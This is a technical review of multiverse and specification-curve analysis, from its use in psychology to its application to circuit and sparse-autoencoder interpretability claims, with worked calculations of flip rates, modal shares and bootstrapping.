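| Religiosity, first study | p = 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
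| Religiosity, second study | p = 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | p = 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | p = 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | p = 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

The first row is the most damaging because 6% of its tests were significant, close to the roughly 5% expected on average if fertility had no effect. The original p-value of 0.012 was therefore unusual among the results the same data could have produced.

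The results near 50% are harder to interpret. A reader with a good reason to prefer one definition of fertility can look up the results for that definition and ignore the rest. Steegen et al. conclude that if there is no such reason, the data are too weak to settle the question.

Their grid of results can also help improve the next study. Rewording the ambiguous answer about relationships would remove a choice and cut the number of combinations from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second. Pre-registration would not have this benefit, because it commits researchers to one of the 120 analyses and leaves the results of the others unknown.

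### Plotting the specification curve

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method that adds a statistical test. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. Researchers using the method choose the specifications, plot the results, and then test all the results together.

To be included, a specification must be a sensible test of the theory, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another specification. For instance, a researcher might reasonably analyse either log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1), but including both would count nearly the same analysis twice. If there are too many specifications to run, a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

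They applied this to a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics published four letters disputing the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices:

- which storms to leave out as outliers (the original paper dropped Katrina, with 1,833 deaths, and Audrey, with 416);
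- whether to rate the femininity of a name on a scale or just classify it as male or female;
- which other variables to adjust for;
- which type of regression to use;
- whether femininity should matter for all storms or more for destructive ones.

The options gave 1,728 specifications, and the team converted the result of each into the number of extra deaths predicted for a feminine name.

A specification curve plots these estimates from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, a column of marks shows which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the low estimates used the same type of regression. The hurricane estimates ran from about 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were above zero, but only 37 were statistically significant. Even with the original selection of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made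 the published effect non-significant.

In 1983, the economist Leamer proposed a similar method, extreme bounds analysis, under which a relationship is robust only if it is significant in every model. A single poor specification can therefore disqualify a real relationship. A specification curve has no such cut-off, so researchers need another way to judge the results as a whole.

### Testing the whole curve

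The 1,704 positive estimates all come from the same 94 or fewer hurricanes, and many of the specifications differ only slightly, so the estimates are not 1,704 separate pieces of evidence. If chance made feminine-named storms a little deadlier in these data, nearly every specification would show that difference.

The third step is to measure how many specifications would be significant by chance. The team shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which broke any link between names and deaths but left the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant. The joint p-value is therefore 425/500, or 0.85, so the 37 significant results in the original data are no evidence of an effect.

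They also tested the median estimate and the share of estimates in the predicted direction. The table shows all three tests for the hurricane finding and two findings from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. The joint p-values are in brackets.

| Finding | Median effect | Estimates in the predicted direction | Also significant |
|---|---|---|---|
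| Feminine hurricane names mean more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (below 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (below 0.002) |
| A better résumé helps Black applicants less | 2.0 points less (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

The evidence for fewer callbacks is strong, but the evidence that a better résumé helps less is weak. The second row also shows that unanimous estimates can be weak evidence. All 90 estimates pointed the same way, but the p-value for this was 0.125. Since the calculation counts ties as half, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must have been unanimous too.

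In the third row, the median passes at 0.05 but the other two measures fail, so a researcher should decide in advance which measure will count.

Shuffling assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is not quite true because Atlantic hurricanes had only women's names until 1979. If earlier storms were deadlier for other reasons, the naming practice would create a false link between feminine names and deaths. That would make the test more likely to find an effect, yet it found none. For data without random assignment, specification-curve analysis uses bootstrapping, which resamples the observations to imitate data with no effect.

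The joint test can also correct for specifications that are unreliable on their own. In the supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) simulated data with no effect and analysed them with a type of regression whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a significant result more than 40% of the time. The joint tests did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate, because the resampled data violated the assumptions in the same way.

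### How much the choices matter in practice

A multiverse contains only the choices that its designer thought of. Many-analyst studies avoid this limit by giving the same data and question to independent teams. In the best-known one, by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

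Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams a question about immigration and public support for social policy, then coded the decisions each team had made. Balaji and colleagues report that the identified elements explained 2.6% of the variance in the results and that 95.2% remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may come from decisions that nobody coded, or from the way decisions combine. A multiverse built from a list of the obvious choices may therefore miss most of what makes results differ.

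Teams disagree partly because they answer different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the red-card study and found much less variation among analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. Bertran and colleagues therefore fixed the quantity in advance when they replaced human teams with AI agents. In almost 5,000 runs on three data sets, the agents still reached conflicting conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible without encouraging the agents to search for a supporting result had a much smaller effect.

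An example from software engineering shows why a multiverse is useful and why it needs careful reading. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study that Cassee had co-written. The original study had found that when open-source projects adopt continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each code change, reviewers discuss changes less but the number of changes stays the same. Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions to produce 3,072 pipelines, and only six reproduced the original findings. The rest split into three roughly equal groups: those that failed to confirm at least one claim, those with at least one "opposite" result, and those in which at least one model could not be fitted.

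This sounds worse than it is, because a pipeline counted as a reproduction only if it matched the original on the sign and significance of three numbers in each of four models. About 20% of pipelines did so for each of the two measures of discussion. The "opposite" group also includes any pipeline that found a significant effect where the original had found none.

All six matching pipelines divided time into 45-day periods, whereas the original study used 30-day periods. The pipeline with the original settings therefore failed to reproduce the original result, which suggests that the rebuilt analysis differed from the original in some other way. Comparing the pipelines with each other is more informative, because changing only the period length changed the outcome in 86% of cases, while changing the rounding method did so in 2%.

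Other findings hold up well. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalysed a study which found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, and most of the uncertainty intervals excluded zero. Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting combinations that fail to run, since researchers often change settings to get around such failures without reporting the change.

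### When poor specifications hide a real effect

A multiverse can make a true finding look fragile by mixing a few good analyses with many bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly this happens. Five choices with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better for every choice, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option throughout. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median result of such a multiverse mostly reflects the bad analyses.

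They propose three checks of whether options are really interchangeable.

The specifications in a multiverse may not measure the same thing equally well. One multiverse on teenagers' well-being and technology use included more than 15,000 measures made from single questionnaire items and combinations of items. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores was signal and the rest was noise. A single item had a reliability of about 0.14. Noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.27 with the full questionnaire and 0.11 with one item. That difference comes from measurement noise, so it isn't evidence about whether the finding is robust.

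**Do the analyses estimate the same effect?** Adjusting for another variable can change which effect an analysis estimates. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure removes the effect that an unadjusted analysis measures, so the two analyses should give different results.

**Are they equally precise?** Excluding half the participants makes a real effect less likely to reach significance, even if the estimate stays the same.

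The answers determine what to do with each choice:

| Type of choice | What the researcher knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | There is good reason to expect the options to work equally well | Include them all |
| N (not equivalent) | One option is better for a reason the researcher can state | Keep the better option |
| U (uncertain) | There is too little information to tell | Include them, but treat the analysis as exploratory |

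This way of sorting choices is sound, but it requires knowledge that researchers often lack. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, expect type U to be common in social science. They also warn that, without pre-registration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent by checking which ones support their result. Sorting the choices before running any analyses guards against this.

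Which options belong in a multiverse also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, sees it mainly as a way to criticise a study by showing what its authors could easily have reported instead. For that purpose, an inferior option belongs in the multiverse if researchers in the field use it, but it doesn't belong in an analysis that aims to estimate the effect.

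### Who chooses the specifications

Researchers still choose which analyses to include in a multiverse, and their choices can differ. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that technology use has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disputed some of their choices, ran their own analysis on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' mental health.

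Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no method can remove this kind of judgement. They argue that a biased choice is harder to hide in a whole family of specifications than in a single one, and that the curve shows where two researchers disagree. If the researchers used the same specifications but reported different ones, a shared curve resolves the disagreement. If they disagree about which specifications are valid, more analysis won't help and they need better theory.

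Researchers can also limit their own influence on the list. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for having other people help select the pathways. Balaji and colleagues extract the choices from the code of many completed analyses, which can reveal decisions that the reports never mention. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for several disciplines, covers pre-registration and checks on whether options are defensible and equivalent.

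When each analysis takes a lot of computing time, Linde and colleagues suggest running only the most important combinations. They want researchers to pre-register that selection, because deciding which combinations are important is another researcher degree of freedom.

### Drawing valid conclusions from dependent results

The share of significant specifications depends on which ones are included, so it isn't the probability that a claim is true, though readers can easily mistake it for that. If a result is significant under exclusion rule A but not under rule B, the share is 50%. Replacing A with three almost identical versions raises it to 75% without adding any evidence. Rohrer and colleagues describe an alternative view that treats every result from a justified specification as possible, however few specifications produce it. This avoids the mistake, but only if every specification in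 the set is justified.

Steegen et al. suggested averaging the p-values across specifications as a simple summary. The average is not generally a valid p-value, but twice the average is, no matter how strongly the specifications depend on each other. Doubling the average is often too strict to be useful.

Even a valid joint test can reject only the hypothesis that there is no effect in any specification. Rejecting it shows that there is an effect in at least one specification, but not that most specifications agree or that any particular one is right.

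Newer methods can also test individual specifications. The review *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) describes post-selection inference, which tests both the whole set and each specification, correcting for the number of tests. One version, called PIMA, starts from each observation's contribution to the evidence for an effect. If there is no effect, positive and negative contributions should balance out on average, so the method flips their signs at random many times. It uses the same flips in every specification, which preserves the dependence between them. A specification passes if its real result is stronger than the strongest result across all specifications in nearly every round of flips. The researcher can then choose a specification that passed after seeing all the results and still make a valid claim about it.

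Other approaches weight the specifications by how well they fit, or filter out those that predict the data badly. Saraceno and Calcagnì themselves compare the uncertainty around each estimate as well as the estimate. They represent each specification's result as a probability distribution and measure the distance between distributions. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, their default distance is

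√((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

If one specification predicts 2 extra deaths with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 2 with a standard deviation of 4, an ordinary specification curve puts them at the same height, while this measure puts them 3 apart. The distances are descriptive and don't test anything. They make sense only if all the specifications estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, a large distance may just mean that two specifications estimate different quantities.

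## Running a multiverse analysis on an interpretability claim

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) brought multiverse analysis from psychology to machine learning and applied it to two disputes about how to train neural networks. In both, the answer depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights.

One dispute was about optimisers, the rules for updating those weights. An earlier study found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beat Adam, a popular alternative. Two replications tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore, and found that SGD's advantage disappeared. Each replication needed only one setting where Adam did as well, so neither could show which result was typical.

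Bell and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on an image classifier at 96 combinations of learning rate and epsilon. SGD performed better over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam performed better below 0.001 and, less certainly, at the very highest rates. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance gap, and epsilon almost none. Researchers who tested a single learning rate could therefore have found either optimiser better, depending on the rate they chose.

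The other dispute was whether networks trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data. On two of three image data sets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Each of these two settings explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in accuracy on its own, but 15% to 19% when the analysis included combinations with other settings, so changing one setting at a time would have shown very little. But the evidence that the two settings interact was modest, with odds of about 1.7 to 1, or 3 to 1 without the third data set, on which no network learned anything useful.

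### 15,840 analyses of one circuit

The most detailed multiverse analysis of an interpretability claim appeared in August 2026. It examines a circuit, a set of connections inside a network that supposedly produces a behaviour, and doesn't involve SAEs. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, and the behaviour is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

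The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and a circuit could be part of that evidence. The study was designed to test whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same statement. It crossed seven analysis choices, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Fixed code turned each circuit into a standard statement, so nobody could reword a conclusion after seeing the result.

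The pre-registered grid had 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a statement. Pairs drawn at random from those 7,561 disagreed 73.2% of the time (the flip rate). The most common statement came from 41.1% of them (the modal share).

Of the seven choices, the evaluation metric mattered most. It measures how well the network does the task, for example by how much higher it scores the right name than the wrong one. A connection's importance is the change in this metric when a researcher interferes with the connection, so changing the metric changes the importance of every connection. Comparing only specifications with the same metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, so requiring everyone to use one metric would leave most of the disagreement in place.

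The seed had little effect because it only selected prompts from a single task, and GPT-2's weights never changed. An SAE's seed changes the dictionary itself, so this result is no reason to expect SAE findings to hold with a new seed.

Circuit size, which resulted from the seven choices and ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, had a larger effect than any of the choices themselves. The statement included the size, so circuits of very different sizes disagreed automatically. Removing size from the statement and comparing only circuits of the same size lowered the flip rate to 27.1%.

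Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits, which served as the null baseline:

| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
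| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones at sizes up to 200 connections, which cover about half of the specifications. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, probably because they were spread over every layer. This lowered the overall flip rate for random circuits, which looked more consistent than discovered ones when all sizes were pooled.

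The 27% is also an average over very different cases. Same-size pairs of circuits never disagree at 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and those two sizes account for about 40% of all same-size pairs. Among smaller circuits, same-size pairs disagree about 45% of the time.

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) gave no statement, so the 73.2% flip rate describes only the rest. One of the software's seven documented methods for scoring connections did not run on this task, and some metrics lost more specifications than others. Counting "no statement" as a conclusion would make it the most common one, with a modal share of 52%, and would lower the flip rate to about 67%. Readers need the discard rate for each option to judge which figure is more useful.

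The study covers one small model and one task, so its numbers may not apply to other models or tasks. A pre-registered replication on Pythia-160M had not yet been run when the results appeared.

### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

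The GPT-2 study tried to rule this out by comparing which prompts its circuits got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more than chance. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because circuits that answer nearly at random will also disagree about which prompts they get right. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, close to what picking one of the two names at random would give, and a third of the specifications produced circuits with just 10 connections. A fairer test would include only circuits that reach a minimum accuracy.

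Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the sources of this variation. They began with the importance of single connections in GPT-2 small. Even when they calculated this importance exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average. When they used a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

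They then measured how much whole circuits overlapped, dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts at random, 0.79 with new data sets of the same kind, and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. These overlaps are compatible with the small effect of the seed in the GPT-2 study, since two circuits can differ in many connections and still have the same size and occupy the same layers.

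Changing the method had a larger effect. For a task about comparing years, two methods found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama 3.2 model. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Because the circuits differed in size, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples of the prompts. They also point out that a unique circuit may exist even when the circuits found are unstable, because better estimates might remove some of the variation.

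One procedure does much better on this measure. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different seeds, for 100 classes of images. However, this compares runs of the same procedure, and another defensible procedure might consistently find a different circuit.

### Designing a multiverse for an SAE feature

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full specification curve for a claim about an SAE feature. The closest study is probably *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which crosses three dictionary sizes with three sparsity levels and measures agreement between seeds for each combination. It uses the grid to compare training methods, so it scores whole dictionaries and doesn't show whether a claim about one feature holds.

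Other studies vary fewer choices at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* crosses three values of k with three seeds and six amounts of training data, but uses one dictionary size in its main experiment. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trains 90 SAEs across five types, six sparsity levels and three language models, also at one dictionary size.

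Researchers also commonly start from a baseline and vary its settings. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) did this for SAEs trained on the effects of an image model's neurons on its output. Changing the seed or the L1 penalty had little effect on reconstruction. But SAEs trained with different seeds can all reconstruct well without learning the same features.

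A multiverse for one feature could look like this. Suppose a team has found a feature for legal citations in a GPT-2 dictionary and claims that it is a stable unit. A new dictionary supports the claim if it contains a feature that matches the original's decoder vector and whose label also names legal citations. The team varies five choices:

| Choice | Options | Number | New training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
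| Dictionary size | 8,192; 16,384; 32,768; 65,536 | 4 | Yes |
| Sparsity setting | k = 32, 64 or 128 | 3 | Yes |
| Seed for the starting weights | Five new seeds per setting | 5 | Yes |
| Labelling rule | One person; two different language models | 3 | No |
| Match threshold | Cosine of 0.7 or 0.8 | 2 | No |

The first three choices require 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 dictionaries. The team can apply all six combinations of labelling rule and threshold to each one, which gives 360 specifications from 60 training runs. The 60 do not include the dictionary in which the team found the feature.

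The GPT-2 circuit study offers useful rules for this design. Each option should come with a reason or a published example. Fixed code should classify each result as "supported", "not supported" or "unscoreable", and the team shouldn't repair runs that fail. The team should also name one labelling rule and one threshold in advance as the main analysis, such as the person's labels and a cosine of 0.7.

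If the claim is about the effect of removing a feature, the team also has to fix the tokens on which it measures that effect. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that researchers often choose tokens based on the dictionary, for example by measuring where the feature is most active. With published Gemma Scope dictionaries, this often leads to different tokens even for features the dictionaries encode almost identically. In the study, holding the tokens fixed largely removed an apparent difference between dictionaries.

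### Calculating the modal share and flip rate

Suppose that in the main analysis, 36 of the 60 dictionaries support the claim and 24 don't. The modal share is 36/60, or 0.60. For N specifications, of which n₁ give one conclusion, n₂ another, and so on, the flip rate is

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

Here that is 1 − (36 × 35 + 24 × 23) / (60 × 59), or 0.49. Equivalently, 36 × 24 = 864 of the 1,770 possible pairs disagree.

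With 60 dictionaries and two possible conclusions, the numbers go together like this:

| Dictionaries in support | Modal share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A flip rate of 0.49 is almost the worst possible for a yes-or-no claim. It isn't directly comparable to the circuit study's 73.2%, because a statement with many possible versions can have a much higher flip rate.

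The team also needs a baseline for these numbers. It can run the same matching, without training anything new, on 100 control features from the original dictionary that are active about as often as the legal-citation feature. If a typical control feature has a match in about as many dictionaries, the result is evidence more about these SAEs in general than about legal citations.

### Why resampling must respect the 60 training runs

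The six specifications that share a dictionary aren't independent, because all six fail if the dictionary has nothing close to the original feature. Suppose the six always agree and 60% of specifications support the claim. Treating all 360 specifications as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points, whereas treating only the 60 dictionaries as independent gives about ±12.

Bootstrapping should therefore resample whole dictionaries. Within each of the 12 combinations of size and sparsity, the team draws five dictionaries with replacement from the five it trained and keeps all six specifications for each one drawn. It then recalculates the modal share and repeats the process a few thousand times. The sizes and sparsity levels stay fixed because the team chose them on purpose, whereas the seeds are a sample of those it could have used.

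Reusing a seed at several values of k would undermine this, because dictionaries of the same size would then start from the same weights. The simplest solution is to use 60 different seeds.

A bootstrap sample can also include the same dictionary twice, and two copies always give the same result. This barely affects the flip rate across all 60, but in a group of five, about a fifth of the pairs would be copies on average, which makes the flip rate too low. The circuit study had this problem in groups of two to five specifications and reported those flip rates without intervals.

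Counting pairs of dictionaries as independent results overstates the evidence in a similar way. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compared a matching score across topics in its GPT-2 tests. With 6,144 features, the difference between topics had the same sign in all ten pairs of seeds, but those pairs came from only five SAEs. With 3,072 features and ten seeds, the interval for the difference included zero.

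### Reading the curve by axis

A specification curve of yes-or-no results is just a step. It is more informative to plot the best cosine in each dictionary from lowest to highest, draw lines at the two match thresholds, and mark the size, sparsity and labels underneath. The team can then count how often the claim holds for each combination. In the example, the 36 supporting dictionaries might be distributed like this, with five seeds in each cell:

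| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 of 15 |
| 16,384 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 of 15 |
| 32,768 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 15 |

The claim holds in 28 of the 30 dictionaries with up to 16,384 features but in only 8 of the 30 larger ones, so the overall modal share of 0.60 describes none of these rows well.

To measure how much each choice matters, the team can recalculate the flip rate using only pairs that agree on that choice:

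| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Same sparsity setting | 0.48 |
| Same dictionary size | 0.26 |
| Same size and sparsity setting | 0.27 |

Fixing the dictionary size removes almost half of the disagreement, while fixing the sparsity setting removes hardly any. Dictionaries that differ only in their seed (last row) still disagree 27% of the time, mostly at the two larger sizes, where the claim no longer holds reliably.

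Many researchers instead fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, and use the coefficients to measure each choice's importance. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that these measures can be wrong if the regression fits the multiverse badly. For example, a regression without interaction terms would have missed the link between batch size and learning rate that Bell and colleagues found. The table of counts avoids this problem but becomes hard to read with more than three or four choices.

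A difference between two dictionary sizes may also come from a difference in L0 or dead features. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore changes one factor at a time, with 13 seeds on each side, and matches sparsity first when it would otherwise change too. The raw difference is also worth reporting, because explained variance in that paper varied so little between seeds (a standard deviation of about 0.001) that even a trivial difference was large relative to this variation.

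### Choices that change the question

A claim about a stable feature should hold for nearly every seed. It need not hold at every dictionary size, because a larger dictionary may split a legal citation feature into separate features for statutes and court cases. A failure at 65,536 features may therefore only mean that several features now represent the concept.

| Choice | Should the claim survive a change? | What to report |
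|---|---|---|
| Seed | Yes | Flip rate between seeds at each setting |
| Labelling rule | Yes, if all the rules define the concept in the same way | Results for each rule |
| Match threshold | Within a reasonable range | Results across the whole range |
| Dictionary size | Only if the claim covers several sizes | A separate result for each size |
| Sparsity setting | Only if the claim covers several levels | A separate result for each level |

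As in social science, the team should sort its choices before running the analysis. Reporting each dictionary size separately also limits the effect of an arbitrary grid. In the example, dropping the largest dictionaries would raise the modal share from 0.60 to 0.76 without any new evidence, but it would not change the results for the other three sizes.

The claim in the example could then become: "A matching feature for legal citations appeared in 28 of 30 new dictionaries with 8,192 or 16,384 features and k between 32 and 128, and in 8 of 30 with 32,768 or 65,536 features."

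The team shouldn't assume that the feature stays absent at every dictionary size above 65,536. Peng and colleagues predict that a broad feature can disappear as the dictionary grows, then return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrower ones. They found instances of this when they tested text-embedding models on word prefixes, geography and species. Recovery at every level of these hierarchies was best at one of the two largest sizes, about 65,000 or 131,000 features.

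Circuit research involves choices of this kind too. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2's input and found different circuits as they increased it. They interpret this as a change in the question, since each noise level tests which components respond to disturbances of that size. Pooling all noise levels into one flip rate would hide that distinction.

### Running fewer specifications

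The compute time depends mostly on the 60 training runs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that training an SAE with 4,096 features on artificial data takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU, so 60 runs would take 15 to 20 hours. Larger SAEs on a real language model take longer. For comparison, Bell and colleagues used 1,138 GPU hours for their whole project, at a cost of about $775.

Matching takes little compute if the claim concerns one feature, because the team only has to compare one decoder vector with each dictionary. Matching every feature one-to-one across 60 pairs of dictionaries would take 20 days at the rate EleutherAI reports for dictionaries with 131,000 features.

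A team that can't train all 60 dictionaries could train a sample of the grid. With 20 dictionaries, the interval around a modal share of 0.60 widens from about 12 percentage points either side to about 21. Drawing the 20 at random would also leave one or two of the 12 combinations of size and sparsity empty on average. It is better to train one dictionary for each combination and use the other eight runs for extra seeds at the original setting. This gives a rough result for every combination and a better estimate of the seed's effect at the original setting, but it can't show whether the seed matters more at other settings.

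Bell and colleagues sampled more efficiently by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. They then tested the settings expected to reduce the total uncertainty most. For an SAE, the model could predict the best cosine from the dictionary size and k. However, a Gaussian process tends to smooth over sudden changes, such as the collapse in stability between k = 128 and k = 256 in *Neighbor Crowding*. Bell and colleagues also trained only one network at each setting and assumed that random variation was the same across settings. That assumption would be poor for the legal-citations feature, where seeds agree at some dictionary sizes and disagree at others.

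Researchers can use published dictionaries instead of training their own. Lieberum and colleagues released a series of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs come in six sizes, from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, with matching penalty weights. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes dictionaries of varying size and sparsity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 of them, covering seven types of SAE, three sizes, six sparsity levels and two language models. A researcher studying one model with one type of SAE therefore has 18 ready-made dictionaries.

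*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) repeated its analysis on published dictionaries with a higher L0 and on others with 16 times as many features, and its main pattern held each time. But it varied L0 and dictionary size separately, so the result could still differ for a large dictionary with a high L0.

These collections mainly lack a choice of seeds. With one dictionary per setting, a team can't tell whether a feature disappeared because of the dictionary size or the seed. In the example, two of five seeds support the claim at 32,768 features and k = 64, so a single published dictionary could easily have supported the claim or failed to.

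A reasonable compromise is to use published dictionaries to vary size and sparsity, and to train ten more at one of the published settings, each with a new seed. If the results from those ten split six to four on whether the claim holds, chance differences between training runs could explain much of the disagreement among the published dictionaries.

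## Having people label features and measuring their agreement

In the legal-citation example, a new dictionary supported the claim only if its matching feature also had a label that named legal citations. Labelling mistakes can therefore make a stable feature look unstable. Suppose the feature has a match in every new dictionary, but the person writing the labels recognises it only 90% of the time. It would then fail a rule that requires at least 9 passes in 10 new seeds about 26% of the time.

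### How people label a feature

People usually label a feature using a dashboard, a page of text samples that highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. They look for a pattern, write a short description of it, and often rate whether the feature is interpretable (Yes, Maybe or No).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at 30 random features from each SAE. For each feature, they read the 20 examples with the strongest activations and a random sample of weaker ones. A feature passed only if it met a strict standard, such as showing a clear pattern in all 20 top examples that also held in the weaker ones. In GPT-2 small, 60% to 97% of features passed, depending on the layer. Changing any step of this procedure can change these percentages.

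The choice of examples matters because a feature's weaker activations may not follow the pattern in its strongest ones. One feature that Kissane and colleagues studied predicts that "board" comes next when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. Its strong activations fitted this description closely, but some of its weak ones didn't.

Top examples also can't show whether a label is too broad. If a feature is active only on dogs, the label "animals" fits every top example. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make this objection to most earlier human studies. In their own study, they ask people which images contain the labelled concept and correlate the answers with the neuron's activation across its whole range.

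Labelling every image for one neuron would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Oikarinen and colleagues cut this cost by a factor of about 30 by mostly showing raters images likely to affect the correlation.

Rater errors are a bigger problem for rare concepts. Crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine votes using the concept's expected frequency. A majority vote would count either two or three yes votes out of three as a yes, but for a concept expected in 1% of images, three yes votes give a 75% probability that it is present and two give only 6%.

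The cut-off for "interpretable" can matter as much as the examples. If raters answer Yes for 60 features, Maybe for 25 and No for 15, the interpretable share is 60% or 85%, depending on whether Maybe counts as interpretable. Reporting all three counts avoids the problem.

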